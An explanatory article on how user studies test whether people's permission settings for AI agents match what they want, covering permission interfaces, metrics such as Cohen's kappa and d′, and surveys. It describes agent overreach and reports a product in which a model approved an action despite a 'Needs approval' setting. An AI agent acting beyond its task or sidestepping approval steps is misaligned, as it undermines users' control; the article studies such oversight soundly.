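# Do people's trust settings for AI agents match what they want? How user studies test permission interfaces

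## What trust settings are and what a study can compare them with

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses software tools to take actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Because these actions can be hard to undo, the companies that make agents let people choose which actions an agent may take on its own, which need approval and which are forbidden. These choices are trust settings. People make them in a permission interface, the screens where they allow, restrict or review what an agent does.

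Researchers test whether people's trust settings match what they want. "What people want" could mean their answer in a survey, the button they click or a complaint they make the next day, and these can conflict.

### How people control an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, developers connect it to tools, each with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it needs. In a tool call, the model's output names a tool and fills in the inputs, and the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common format that outside services use to publish what they offer.

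Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, explains why permission is difficult for AI agents. An agent can pick up new tools while it is running, so nobody can give the person a complete list of possible actions beforehand. A tool's technical name may not show that it spends money or opens private data, and no central authority checks tool descriptions. But software can hold back a tool call after the agent requests it and before it runs.

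An agent can pause between proposing an action and taking it. In the simplest use of this gap, a runtime prompt asks the person to allow or deny that one action. A company can also have a second model compare the proposed action with the person's original request, then allow it, block it or refer it to the person. Or people can set a standing rule in advance for a whole class of actions, with one of three values: allow, ask or never. An ask rule only postpones the decision, since each action it covers still triggers a runtime prompt.

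Most products combine these. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. They found runtime approval in 15, written rules in 14, and limits on what the agent can reach, such as a list of permitted folders, in 16. They found none that used a model to check each action against the user's request, and concluded that the industry had converged on human control. That conclusion is already dated. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the manual page for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews actions in the person's place and blocks those that go beyond the request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on three of its subscription plans start in that mode from August 14.

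### What current products offer

Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the choices people face. They reviewed 21 proposals, nearly all from research papers, for letting individual users set an agent's permissions. In late May and early June 2026, they also tested five commercial agents using new accounts. Where the product allowed it, they connected a test Gmail account or a folder and asked for a task such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the task under each available setting, then withdrew the permission to see whether the agent lost access.

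| Agent | What the person could set | What Michael and Roesner observed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chat) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", a model sometimes approved the action without notice |
| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Access to a folder, on request | Old sessions kept their access when reopened, and the app offered no way to withdraw it |
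| ChatGPT, chat mode | No approval in advance | A prompt for every action that needed permission |
| ChatGPT, agent mode (remote browser) | Nothing | Actions without prompts, including access to Gmail |
| Codex (desktop) | Approval by the person, which is the default, or review by a model | Model review covered every tool in the session, with no way to pick and choose |

With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft, and the browser's log marked the request as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. A person who had picked that setting would reasonably have expected a prompt. "The setting" can therefore mean either the label on the screen or the software's behaviour, and researchers who record only the label can blame people for a mismatch that the product created.

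Permission rules can have combined effects that their author did not foresee, even when the software follows them exactly. According to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, Claude Code checks "never" rules first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and stops at the first one that matches. So a developer who sets "ask" for a whole cloud-storage program and "allow" for its harmless listing command will still get a prompt for every listing.

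The research proposals differ from the products in how much the user chooses. In five of the 21, the user never states a rule, and the system predicts one from the request or the context. Six accept rules in ordinary language, five offer a fixed menu much like phone permissions (one proposal does both), and the rest use security labels, structured rules or program code. Only six clearly let people change or revoke a permission later. Two of the others revise their rules based on what the user allows and denies, but give the user no way to prevent or reverse the revisions. Michael and Roesner object that a decision made once may not hold in all future circumstances.

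Commercial products also blur this distinction, though more openly. A typical Claude Code prompt offers "Yes" and, below it, "Yes, and don't ask again" for that kind of command. The second answer saves a rule for later sessions, so someone hurrying through a task can create a standing rule without stopping to think about it. Many people will also never change the settings, so a researcher will find the company's default on their machine, which isn't quite a considered choice either.

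Michael and Roesner studied closed software whose behaviour can vary between runs, and they had no user participants. Their survey establishes what was available in early summer 2026, but not whether anybody wanted it.

### Trust and reliance

A person's trust settings may not show how much they trust the agent. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that AI researchers still take as their starting point, Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. By "agent" they mean a machine or another person. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour, such as engaging the autopilot or leaving it off.

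They place trust and reliance in a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also matter.

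Choosing a setting and answering a prompt are both behaviour, which can differ from trust. Someone may distrust an agent but set "allow" for everything because the prompts became unbearable, or trust it completely but set "ask" because an employer requires it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study of students choosing between human experts and AI systems, offers some evidence of this difference with current AI. It reports that students trusted the experts more but relied more on the AI, which they found socially easier to approach. The finding comes from interviews and from students thinking aloud, and it concerns answers to questions, so it supports the distinction between trust and behaviour more than it shows how large the gap is for agents that spend money.

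Much of the older research is about calibration, or how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do. In this sense, overtrust means trusting the machine more than its capabilities justify. Studies of permission settings usually examine whether the settings match what the person wants. Someone may not want an agent to read their private messages, even if they know it can do so accurately.

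### Four records a study can keep

A researcher can catch a person's wishes at four moments, and each leaves a different record.

The earliest is the stated preference, which is what a person says when asked what an agent should be allowed to do. The question is often a vignette, a short written scenario. Such questions are easy to ask and can cover actions that no agent has yet taken, but the answers have no consequences.

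The chosen setting is the standing rule or mode, such as automatic review, that a person selects on a permission interface. Unlike a survey answer, it affects what the agent can do. But the person can choose only from the options the product offers. If there is a single rule for all spending, they cannot record that they would allow taxis but not upgrades.

The runtime decision is the person's actual answer to a prompt that appears while the agent is running. It concerns a single action, often with the amount and recipient on the screen, and the person makes it while doing something else. A log of these answers does not show how much thought went into them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, advises designers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because approval may reflect fatigue.

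The last thing a study can compare settings with is the person's later judgement of an action, given after seeing that it was carried out. By then the person knows the outcome, which helps them judge the action but also distorts their judgement, because a bad outcome can make a sensible decision look foolish.

Few studies collect all four from the same people. Yan collected them from the participants who wrote standing rules in an experiment with a simulated agent.

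### Two standards of correctness

Even with the records, the researcher still has to say what the right outcome would have been. Yan distinguishes two standards for this that people easily confuse.

A study can compare trust settings with whether the task called for the agent's action. If someone asks an agent to arrange a ride to the airport, paying for the ride is part of the job. Reading their bank transactions to help with the trip budget goes beyond it. Such an action is overreach, even when it is meant to help.

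The other standard is whether the person wanted the agent to take that kind of action without asking first. An action can meet either standard and fail the other. Someone may want the ride booked but still want to see the price first. An agent might ring the airport to confirm a flight without being told to, and the traveller might be delighted.

Both standards can be hard to establish. In a scripted experiment, the researchers write the task, so they can label each action in advance as required or as overreach. Real requests are less precise. Wang and colleagues give the example of "fix this bug", which doesn't specify which files the agent may change, so two careful readers could draw the boundary in different places. Only the person can supply the second standard, and the researcher learns of it only through the four records, which may conflict.

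### A 25-dollar purchase

Take an invented traveller, Ruth. The purchase comes from Yan's script; the rest of the story is made up.

On Monday Ruth says in a survey that an agent should never buy an optional travel extra she did not ask for. On Tuesday she sets up a real agent for a trip, and the permission interface gives her one rule for all spending. "Never" would stop it from booking the airport ride she needs, and "allow" seems reckless, so she picks "ask". On Thursday her flight is two hours late. A prompt appears for a 25-dollar airport lounge pass, and she taps "Allow". The following week she reviews a list of what the agent did and marks the purchase as not what she wanted, because the lounge had been full and she had left after ten minutes.

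Ruth's four records are "never", "ask", "allow" and "unwanted", yet she may have been careful and honest each time. On Monday she was thinking about extras in general. On Tuesday the menu had no option for the distinction she cared about. By Thursday she knew about the delay, and a week later she knew about the crowd. If the lounge had been quiet and an armchair free, the last record might well have been "fine with it". She may also have tapped "Allow" without reading the prompt, and the log would look the same.

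Did her settings match what she wanted? It depends on which records the researcher puts side by side.

| Comparison | What it tests | Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference and chosen setting | Whether people turn what they say into a rule | Differ: "never" became "ask" |
| Chosen setting and runtime decision | Whether the rule decides as the person would have decided | No conflict possible: "ask" permits either answer |
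| Stated preference and runtime decision | Whether an earlier answer predicts what people do | Differ |
| Runtime decision and later judgement | Whether people stand by their approvals | Differ |
| Runtime decision and the task | Whether the person stops overreach | She let it through |

One researcher could report that the interface worked, since Ruth asked to be consulted and the agent consulted her. Another could report that it failed twice on the same purchase, because it let through something she had ruled out on Monday and regretted a week later. An agreement rate is the share of cases in which two things agree, so researchers have to name those two things before the rate means anything.

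The comparison in the table's second row can mislead because no runtime decision can contradict an ask rule. If a researcher counts every answered prompt as a match, people who set "ask" for everything will appear to have perfect settings. The later judgement can also miss mismatches. In Yan's final review, participants saw only the actions that the agent had carried out. If Ruth had denied the lounge pass and regretted it after two hours on the floor by the gate, that review would have given her no place to say so.

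## How to measure agreement between settings and behaviour

Suppose Ruth's agent asks her to approve 100 actions over a year. A researcher then reviews all of them with her, including those she refused, and finds that she wanted 90 and did not want the other 10. When prompted, she had approved 88 of the wanted actions and 7 of the unwanted ones.

| | Wanted | Unwanted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 88 | 7 | 95 |
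| Refused | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Most measures of agreement start from four counts like these, but how well Ruth seems to have done varies greatly depending on the measure. A useful comparison is her brother Tom, also invented, who got the same 100 requests and wanted the same 90 actions, but approved all 100 without reading them.

The same table works for other comparisons. The columns could hold Ruth's stated preferences, or the rows could hold her standing rules. But if Ruth sets a rule to "allow" or "never", no prompt appears, so there is no runtime decision to compare with the rule. The researcher has to ask her about those actions separately, either in a later review or with extra prompts that the product would not have shown.

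### The agreement rate

The agreement rate is the simplest measure:

agreement rate = (wanted and approved + unwanted and refused) / all actions

For Ruth this is (88 + 3) / 100, or 91%. The measure needs only two answers per action and is easy to understand. But Tom, who made no judgements at all, still scores 90%.

Anyone who approves everything, as Tom does, gets an agreement rate equal to the base rate, the share of actions that were wanted. Researchers set that share when they write the tasks. In Yan's scripted day, 11 of the 18 actions belonged to the task and 7 were overreach, so Tom would score 61% against the task. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) included data that the task did not need in 5 of its 20 permission questions. If refusing was the right answer to those 5, Tom would score 75% by behaving the same way. An agreement rate therefore means little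 without the approve-everything score, and rates from studies with different mixes of actions are not comparable.

### Separate rates for the two errors

A researcher can avoid much of this problem by counting the two kinds of error separately:

unwanted approval rate = unwanted actions approved / all unwanted actions

unwanted refusal rate = wanted actions refused / all wanted actions

Ruth approved 7 of the 10 actions she did not want, an unwanted approval rate of 70%, and refused 2 of the 90 she wanted, an unwanted refusal rate of about 2%. Tom's rates are 100% and 0%. If the mix of actions changed but Ruth behaved in the same way, her rates would stay the same.

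The percentage depends on the denominator. Of the 95 actions Ruth approved, 7 (7%) were unwanted. This figure is also correct, but it measures how often an approval turns out badly, while the 70% measures how well the prompts protect her. A review limited to completed actions, like Yan's, can produce only the 7%, because it does not show how many of the refused actions were unwanted.

These rates are also imprecise when one kind of action is rare. If there are only ten unwanted actions, a single tap changes Ruth's unwanted approval rate by ten percentage points. This matters when researchers decide how large a study has to be.

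### Cohen's kappa

Another response to Tom's 90% is to subtract the agreement that he could reach without any judgement. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, does this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate. The chance term, p_e, is the agreement one would expect if the two sets of answers had nothing to do with each other. Ruth approved 95% of the actions and wanted 90%. If her approvals were unrelated to her wishes, an action would be both approved and wanted with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and both refused and unwanted with probability 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. So p_e is 0.86, and

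κ = (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.36

Tom approved 100%, which makes his p_e equal to his agreement rate of 0.90, so his kappa is zero.

Falls like the one from 91% agreement to a kappa of 0.36 are common when one answer dominates. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether the animals were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53, or 88%, yet kappa was 0.18 because 52 of the agreements were "yes". When the researchers rearranged the counts so that the agreements split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", agreement was still 88% but kappa rose to 0.77. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters agreed on 13 of 14 models, but kappa was 0.00 because nearly all the scores were identical.

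*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) attributes the effect to either a very common outcome or at least one rater who leans heavily towards that outcome. A permission study can easily have both, since most of the actions may be wanted and people may, like Tom, approve nearly everything.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes. Gwet objects that the chance term treats every rating as if the rater had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure when the subjects are much alike. Gwet's alternative, AC1, has a different chance term and stays high when one answer dominates. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than kappa. It also cites a warning from Vach and Gerke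 that replacing one with the other changes the underlying model and so answers a different question.

Replacing kappa with AC1 would be a mistake for permission prompts. AC1 takes chance agreement to be 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "yes" in the two sets of answers, which gives Ruth 0.90 and Tom 0.89. Another remedy, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is 2 × p_o − 1 and gives them 0.82 and 0.80. Both remedies put Tom almost level with his sister again. The eye examiners may find it unfair that kappa gives them little credit for agreeing on the common answer, but with prompts, withholding that credit is how one distinguishes people who read them from people who don't.

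Kappa still needs company. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on each answer separately. Call the two counts of disagreement b and c:

positive agreement = 2 × both yes / (2 × both yes + b + c)

negative agreement = 2 × both no / (2 × both no + b + c)

Ruth's positive agreement is 95% and her negative agreement is 40%, so the problem is clearly with refusals. Another suggestion is to calculate the highest kappa that the totals allow. Ruth approved 95 actions but wanted only 90, so at least 5 approvals had to be wrong, and her kappa could not have exceeded 0.64.

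Kappa also assumes that each pair of ratings is independent of the others, but Ruth's 100 decisions all come from the same person. Kowalska and colleagues describe the same problem with two eyes from one dog, where ignoring the connection makes the results look more precise than they are. According to *Assessing method agreement for paired repeated binary measurements administered by multiple raters* (2018), applying kappa directly to repeated measurements can also worsen the effect of a skewed base rate. The paper proposes computing kappa from a mixed model, a regression that allows for differences between subjects. Yan's main analysis also used a mixed model, which allowed for differences between participants and between actions.

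### d′ and c

Kappa does not show why Ruth approved seven things she did not want. She may have been unable to recognise them, or she may have partly recognised them and tapped "Allow" anyway. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* distinguishes discriminability, which is how well the evidence separates two states of the world, from response bias, which is how cautiously someone sets the threshold for saying yes.

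We can treat each proposed action as giving Ruth some impression of how acceptable it is. Wanted actions make a better impression on average than unwanted ones, but the two groups overlap. She approves any action whose impression passes her threshold. The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The measure c is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a negative c means she leans towards approval.

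Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of wanted actions that the person approved, and F is the unwanted approval rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. For Ruth, z(0.978) is 2.01 and z(0.70) is 0.52, so d′ is about 1.5 and c is about −1.3.

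So Ruth can tell wanted from unwanted actions reasonably well, but her threshold is so low that she approves most of the unwanted ones. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, she would approve 77% of the wanted actions and 23% of the unwanted ones, and her agreement rate would fall from 91% to 77%. When most actions are wanted, ranking people by agreement favours those who approve almost everything.

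The distinction also affects which fix a designer should choose. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in the inspectors' threshold, so remedies meant to improve their ability to spot faults would fail. Approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they see more prompts, might lower d′ if they stop reading. If they still read but have become more lenient, c would fall but d′ would not, and clearer prompts might help little.

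d′ is calculated from only the two rates, so it does not change with the base rate as long as the person's behaviour stays the same. In the next table, Ruth's approval rates stay fixed and only the mix of actions changes.

| Unwanted actions | Ruth's agreement | Tom's agreement | Ruth's kappa | Ruth's d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 99% | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 91% | 90% | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 64% | 50% | 0.28 | 1.5 |

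When unwanted actions are rare enough, Tom beats her on agreement.

The measure d′ stays the same when the threshold shifts only if the impressions made by wanted and unwanted actions both follow a normal curve with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers cannot test these assumptions with yes-or-no answers. To check the spread, they need graded answers, such as how sure the person is on a scale from 1 to 6.

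Rates of 0 or 1 also cause problems for d′. Tom approved everything, so H and F are both 1, and z(1) is infinite. Most researchers set d′ to zero in such a case. However, a common correction adds 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of actions in each group before calculating the rates. Tom's rates become 90.5 / 91 and 10.5 / 11, which gives a d′ of 0.85. This score implies that he distinguished between the two groups, when it is above zero only because one group has 90 actions and the other has 10.

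Using equal numbers of each kind of case solves this problem. *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* gave each doctor 24 vignettes in which an urgent referral was right and 24 in which it was not. A doctor who referred every patient would get a d′ of zero, because the correction is the same for both groups. The researchers also fitted a regression that needs no correction and accounts for each doctor giving many answers. A permission study can copy this design, but it would be less realistic, since participants may become warier than they would be at home if half of an agent's proposals are unwanted.

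### Scoring an ask rule

All these formulas require a yes or a no, but an ask rule is neither, so the result can depend on how ask rules are scored. In Yan's experiment, 35 participants wrote 140 standing rules, of which 114 were "ask", 10 "allow" and 16 "never". The rules were applied to 245 overreach actions. The ask rules sent 199 of these to a prompt, the allow rules let 15 run, and the never rules blocked 31. How often the rules agreed with the standard that overreach should not happen depends on whether the 199 prompts count as agreement.

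| Treatment of ask rules | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 31 blocked, of 46 actions that a rule settled | 67% agreement |
| Count them as agreement | 31 blocked + 199 sent to a prompt, of 245 | 94% agreement |
| Report them separately | 26 of 140 rules settled a decision | 19% of rules decisive |

When prompted, participants approved 133 of the 199 actions. In the end, only 97 of the 245 actions (40%) did not happen, which no one would have expected from either agreement figure.

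Excluding ask rules leaves a figure that covers fewer than a fifth of the actions. Those actions are also unusual, because their rules come from people who were willing to decide in advance about that kind of action.

Researchers can reasonably count "ask" as agreement when they compare a stated preference with the chosen setting, because both can take the value "ask". This doesn't work when they are testing whether a rule predicted a decision, because an interface would score higher the more decisions it left to the user.

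Reporting the share of decisive rules avoids both distortions, provided the study also reports how often those rules were right and what people did at the prompts that the ask rules produced. Researchers in other fields treat non-committal answers similarly. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) let participants answer "Not sure" when judging whether a teammate was an AI or a human. It reported those answers without counting them as either "AI" or "human" when calculating d′. The same treatment would suit the "Not sure" option in Yan's final review.

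### Blocked overreach and completed tasks

When the standard is the task rather than the person's wishes, Yan uses two rates:

overreach-blocking rate = overreach actions blocked / all overreach actions

required-completion rate = required actions carried out / all required actions

Both describe the final outcome, whether a rule, a reviewing model or the person decided it, so they can be used to compare permission systems that work in quite different ways.

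An interface can easily raise its blocking rate by blocking more actions, including necessary ones. An interface that stopped all 18 actions in Yan's scripted day would block 100% of the overreach, but it would also leave the traveller without a ride to the airport. The less drastic "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, but also 11 actions that the task required.

Averaging the two rates into one score can hide large differences between users. Tom, whose agent may do anything, would block nothing and complete everything, for an average of 50%. Someone who refused every prompt would have an agent that does nothing, and would also average 50%. Any single score also requires a decision about how to weigh the two kinds of error, such as how many unsent messages are as bad as one public post about an empty house. Yan reports the two rates separately.

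The mix of actions also matters. In Yan's script, both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so participants who set "never" for that category could only benefit. The completion rate therefore could not show whether such a rule would be too strict in ordinary life. High completion in every group also does not establish that the groups were equal. Yan had not decided in advance how large a loss would count as negligible, and so does not claim equivalence.

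### Reliance on a recommendation

Some permission interfaces add advice to the prompt, such as a reviewing model's verdict that an action looks safe. The person then has to follow good advice and resist bad advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two ratios for measuring how well people do this. The participant makes a decision, sees the advice, and decides again.

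relative AI reliance = times the person switched to correct advice / times the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a correct answer against wrong advice / times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Both ratios depend on the first decision. If the reviewing model marks the airport ride as safe and Ruth approves it, she may have followed the advice, or she may have been about to approve the ride anyway. Her final answer is the same either way, so Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the advice confirms the first decision.

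The researchers tested the ratios on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The model giving advice was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose 16 reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. When the advice came with the influential words highlighted, relative AI reliance was 39% and relative self-reliance was 69%. Only the rise in AI reliance was statistically significant, and it was borderline (p = 0.05).

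Without explanations, participants switched to correct advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time. They mostly kept their own answer whether the advice was right or wrong, which suggests they were less able to recognise wrong advice than Schemmer and colleagues inferred from the 72%. With explanations, the gap was wider, at 39% for correct advice and 31% for wrong advice.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection to advice-taking, with acceptance of correct advice as H and acceptance of wrong advice as F. It counts only cases in which the person's first decision disagreed with the advice. A rough calculation from Schemmer and colleagues' group averages gives a d′ of about 0.04 without explanations and 0.23 with them.

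Other experiments show that a single score can be misleading. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, which suggests that people became more willing to accept advice whether it was correct or incorrect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations increased adherence to correct and incorrect advice by similar amounts, so the higher score was not evidence that people had become better at telling the two apart.

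Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, 20 of which used some form of multi-step procedure. They describe the measures as still fragmented.

Real permission prompts do not ask for a first decision, and asking for one could change the behaviour under study. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that people form their own prediction before they see the advice, partly so that they do not just anchor on the recommendation. Someone hurrying through prompts may well anchor on it. *Beyond AI advice* shows how to analyse data without first decisions by comparing people who saw the advice with a separate group who did not. This method works for averages but cannot classify any one person's answer.

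A deeper problem with applying the ratios to permissions is that the correct action depends on what the person wants. A hotel review is genuine or fake regardless of what the participant thinks, but Ruth's first decision about whether an agent should buy a lounge pass is part of the evidence about what she wants. If the researcher defines "correct" by that decision, it can never be wrong, and relative AI reliance has no cases to count. The ratios therefore suit studies that judge actions against the task, or that establish the person's wishes independently of their first decision.

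### How steady people's answers are

A person's inconsistency limits how closely any setting can agree with them. Test-retest reliability is how consistently people answer the same question when a researcher asks it again.

Suppose Ruth has a settled view of every action but gives the opposite answer one time in ten, through haste or a passing mood. If a researcher asks her the same question twice, her answers match when both reflect her view (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or when both are slips (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so she agrees with herself 82% of the time. For a slip rate e:

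retest agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If a user's runtime decisions depart from her settled view 10% of the time, a standing rule that captured that view perfectly would still match only 90% of them. Her survey answers would match only 82% if they slipped independently at the same rate. A study that found 80% agreement between stated preferences and runtime decisions would therefore have found almost no mismatch beyond ordinary wavering, even though 80% sounds as if one setting in five were wrong.

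For graded scales the corresponding limit applies to correlations:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the limit is about 0.69. Both formulas assume that the errors on the two occasions are unrelated. Researchers can also rely on them too heavily to explain away disagreement as random error. If Ruth's only problem at the prompts were a 10% slip rate, she would have refused about 9 wanted actions and approved about 1 unwanted one. She actually refused 2 wanted actions and approved 7 unwanted ones, so random slips are a poor explanation of her record.

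The base rate affects reliability too. With the same 10% slips, the kappa between Ruth's two sets of answers would be 0.64 if she wanted half of the actions, but only 0.39 if she wanted 90%. Kraemer and colleagues make this point about subjects who are all much alike. A researcher should therefore measure reliability on the same mix of actions as the main comparison. The interval between the two sets of answers also matters, because people may remember their earlier answers after an hour and may have changed their minds after six months.

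In Yan's study, ask rules triggered prompts for 56 overreach actions after the participant had answered "never" to a matching survey question, and participants approved 24 of them. Nobody answered the same survey question twice, so it is impossible to tell how many of these reversals came from unsteady views and how many were responses to details on the screen. Yan did compare each participant's answers to two questions in the same category, and they differed in 66 of 140 cases. But the two questions described different actions, such as a necessary fee and an optional extra, so a person with steady views could answer them differently.

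Yan's study repeated only one test, and it was of a language model rather than people. The model classified 20 tools by their consequences, ten times each. It gave the ten clear tools the same labels every time, but the action labels for five of the ten difficult tools varied across runs. If people are also less consistent on difficult cases, a retest that uses only easy ones will make their preferences look more stable than they are for doubtful actions, where settings matter most.

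## Surveys and interviews about what people let agents do

The simplest way to learn what people want from an agent is to ask them. Some researchers describe an imagined agent and ask people what it may do, varying the scenario to see how the answers change. Others question people who already use agents. Surveys of these users can measure habits, as far as people know and admit to them. Interviews with a handful of users are too few for that, but they can reveal reasons and problems that nobody had thought to include in a survey.

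Five studies from 2025 and 2026 used these methods. The researchers did not watch anyone answer a real permission prompt, so the studies recorded stated preferences and recollections, not decisions made while an agent was running.

### Training an imagined assistant

For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, the researchers recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and removed two for invalid responses. They built a site on which each participant "trained" a futuristic personal assistant. Participants chose the tools and the data that the assistant would need for various requests. They also decided whether it could share particular pieces of data, and had four possible answers:

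- Share it now and every time after
- Share it now, but check again before the next time
- Withhold it now, but check again before the next time
- Withhold it now and every time after

Each answer determines both what happens now and whether the decision becomes a standing rule. A yes-or-no question would group people who would share their address today with people who never want to be asked about it again.

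On average, participants chose "always" for 34% of the data and "never" for 11%, and wanted the assistant to ask again for the remaining 55%. Yan's participants also chose "ask" for most of their standing rules.

The answers depended heavily on context. Participants chose "always" for 56% of the data in entertainment but only 22% in finance. They also made large distinctions within a single area of life:

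| Area and tool | Always share | Never share |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment: Apple Music | 68% | 0% |
| Entertainment: web browsing | 34% | 8% |
| Travel: weather | 51% | 6% |
| Travel: cloud drive | 18% | 16% |
| Finance: tax management | 23% | 18% |

In the travel questions, the cloud drive held documents such as passport scans and visa records, so a single rule for "travel" would have to cover both the weather forecast and the passport, much like Ruth's single rule for spending. The study can't show whether people were wary of the drive or of the documents, because the travel questions used the drive only for such documents.

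These figures come from people the researchers had deliberately made cautious. Before the main task, participants were asked how much privacy mattered to them and what worried them about it. The researchers cited earlier evidence that such questions make people more careful, and argued that more careful answers would be closer to those of someone training a real assistant. Every permission question also came with a warning that the agent or its tools might collect unnecessary data.

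The argument for this priming is debatable. A person setting up an agent to book a flight may be thinking mostly about the flight. If so, the study probably understates how often people would choose "always" at home. We can't tell by how much, because every participant saw the same questions and warnings.

The researchers also judged whether each permission was "appropriate", meaning that the participant shared the data the request needed and nothing else. Only 19% of participants did this for at least 90% of the data. This measure is based on what the task needed, so the study counted a refusal as an error whenever the request needed the data. Participants withheld their Social Security number in 46% of cases and passport information in 54%. Many of them may have wanted to withhold it, even if that meant booking the flight themselves.

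Participants also shared unneeded data more often when they wrongly thought the request required it (78% of the time) than when they recognized that it did not (38%). The researchers took the 78% as a sign that many users believe an agent even when it is wrong. A simpler explanation is that these participants shared the data because they had themselves judged it necessary.

Many people gave the same answer for every piece of data within an area of life. About 85% allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment, and about as many did so for smart-home devices, compared with 32% to 44% in shopping, finance and travel. This consistency encouraged the researchers to train a model to predict people's permissions. However, this consistency does not show that people would answer the same way a month later.

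### Forty-five tasks in nine areas of life

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI before about whole tasks, not just data sharing. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, with tasks ranging from finding recipes and booking travel to suggesting a diagnosis from symptoms. Each person rated one randomly chosen scenario from every area, which gave 2,601 ratings. Since the same people rated all nine areas, the differences between areas can't be due to different kinds of people answering.

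Participants imagined that an AI system could do the whole task, then rated how much of it they would want the system to do, from 0 ("None") to 4 ("The entire amount"). Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51.

People disagreed sharply about some areas, which the averages don't show. In personal finance, 17% of the answers gave the AI the entire task and 19% gave it nothing, and both shares were among the highest for any area. The average score was 2.07, which looks like a moderate wish for help, but a default setting based on it would suit neither group.

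It is tempting to picture delegation as a slider with the human at one end and the machine at the other. Wheeler and colleagues argue against this picture and distinguish four things that a slider would merge:

- execution: how much of the work the AI does
- collaboration: how much the person stays involved
- leadership: how much the AI directs the activity
- authority: whether important actions need the person's approval

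In a regression that accounted for trust, costs, privacy concerns and other factors, people's collaboration rating was unrelated to how much of the task they wanted to hand over. If delegation were a single scale, people who wanted the AI to do more should have rated collaboration lower. Their written answers also combined requests that a single scale would keep apart. Of the answers the researchers could classify, 66% asked the AI to help or work alongside the person, 48% asked it to carry out the task, and 26% did both. One participant wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask before confirming any of them. That might count as "A lot" on the survey's scale, but it would be "ask" in a permission interface.

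The evidence supports some parts of this argument better than others. The collaboration question asked how much collaboration the task would need to succeed, and a person can believe a task needs their involvement while wishing it didn't. Leadership was also not independent of execution, since people who wanted the AI to lead tended to want it to do more.

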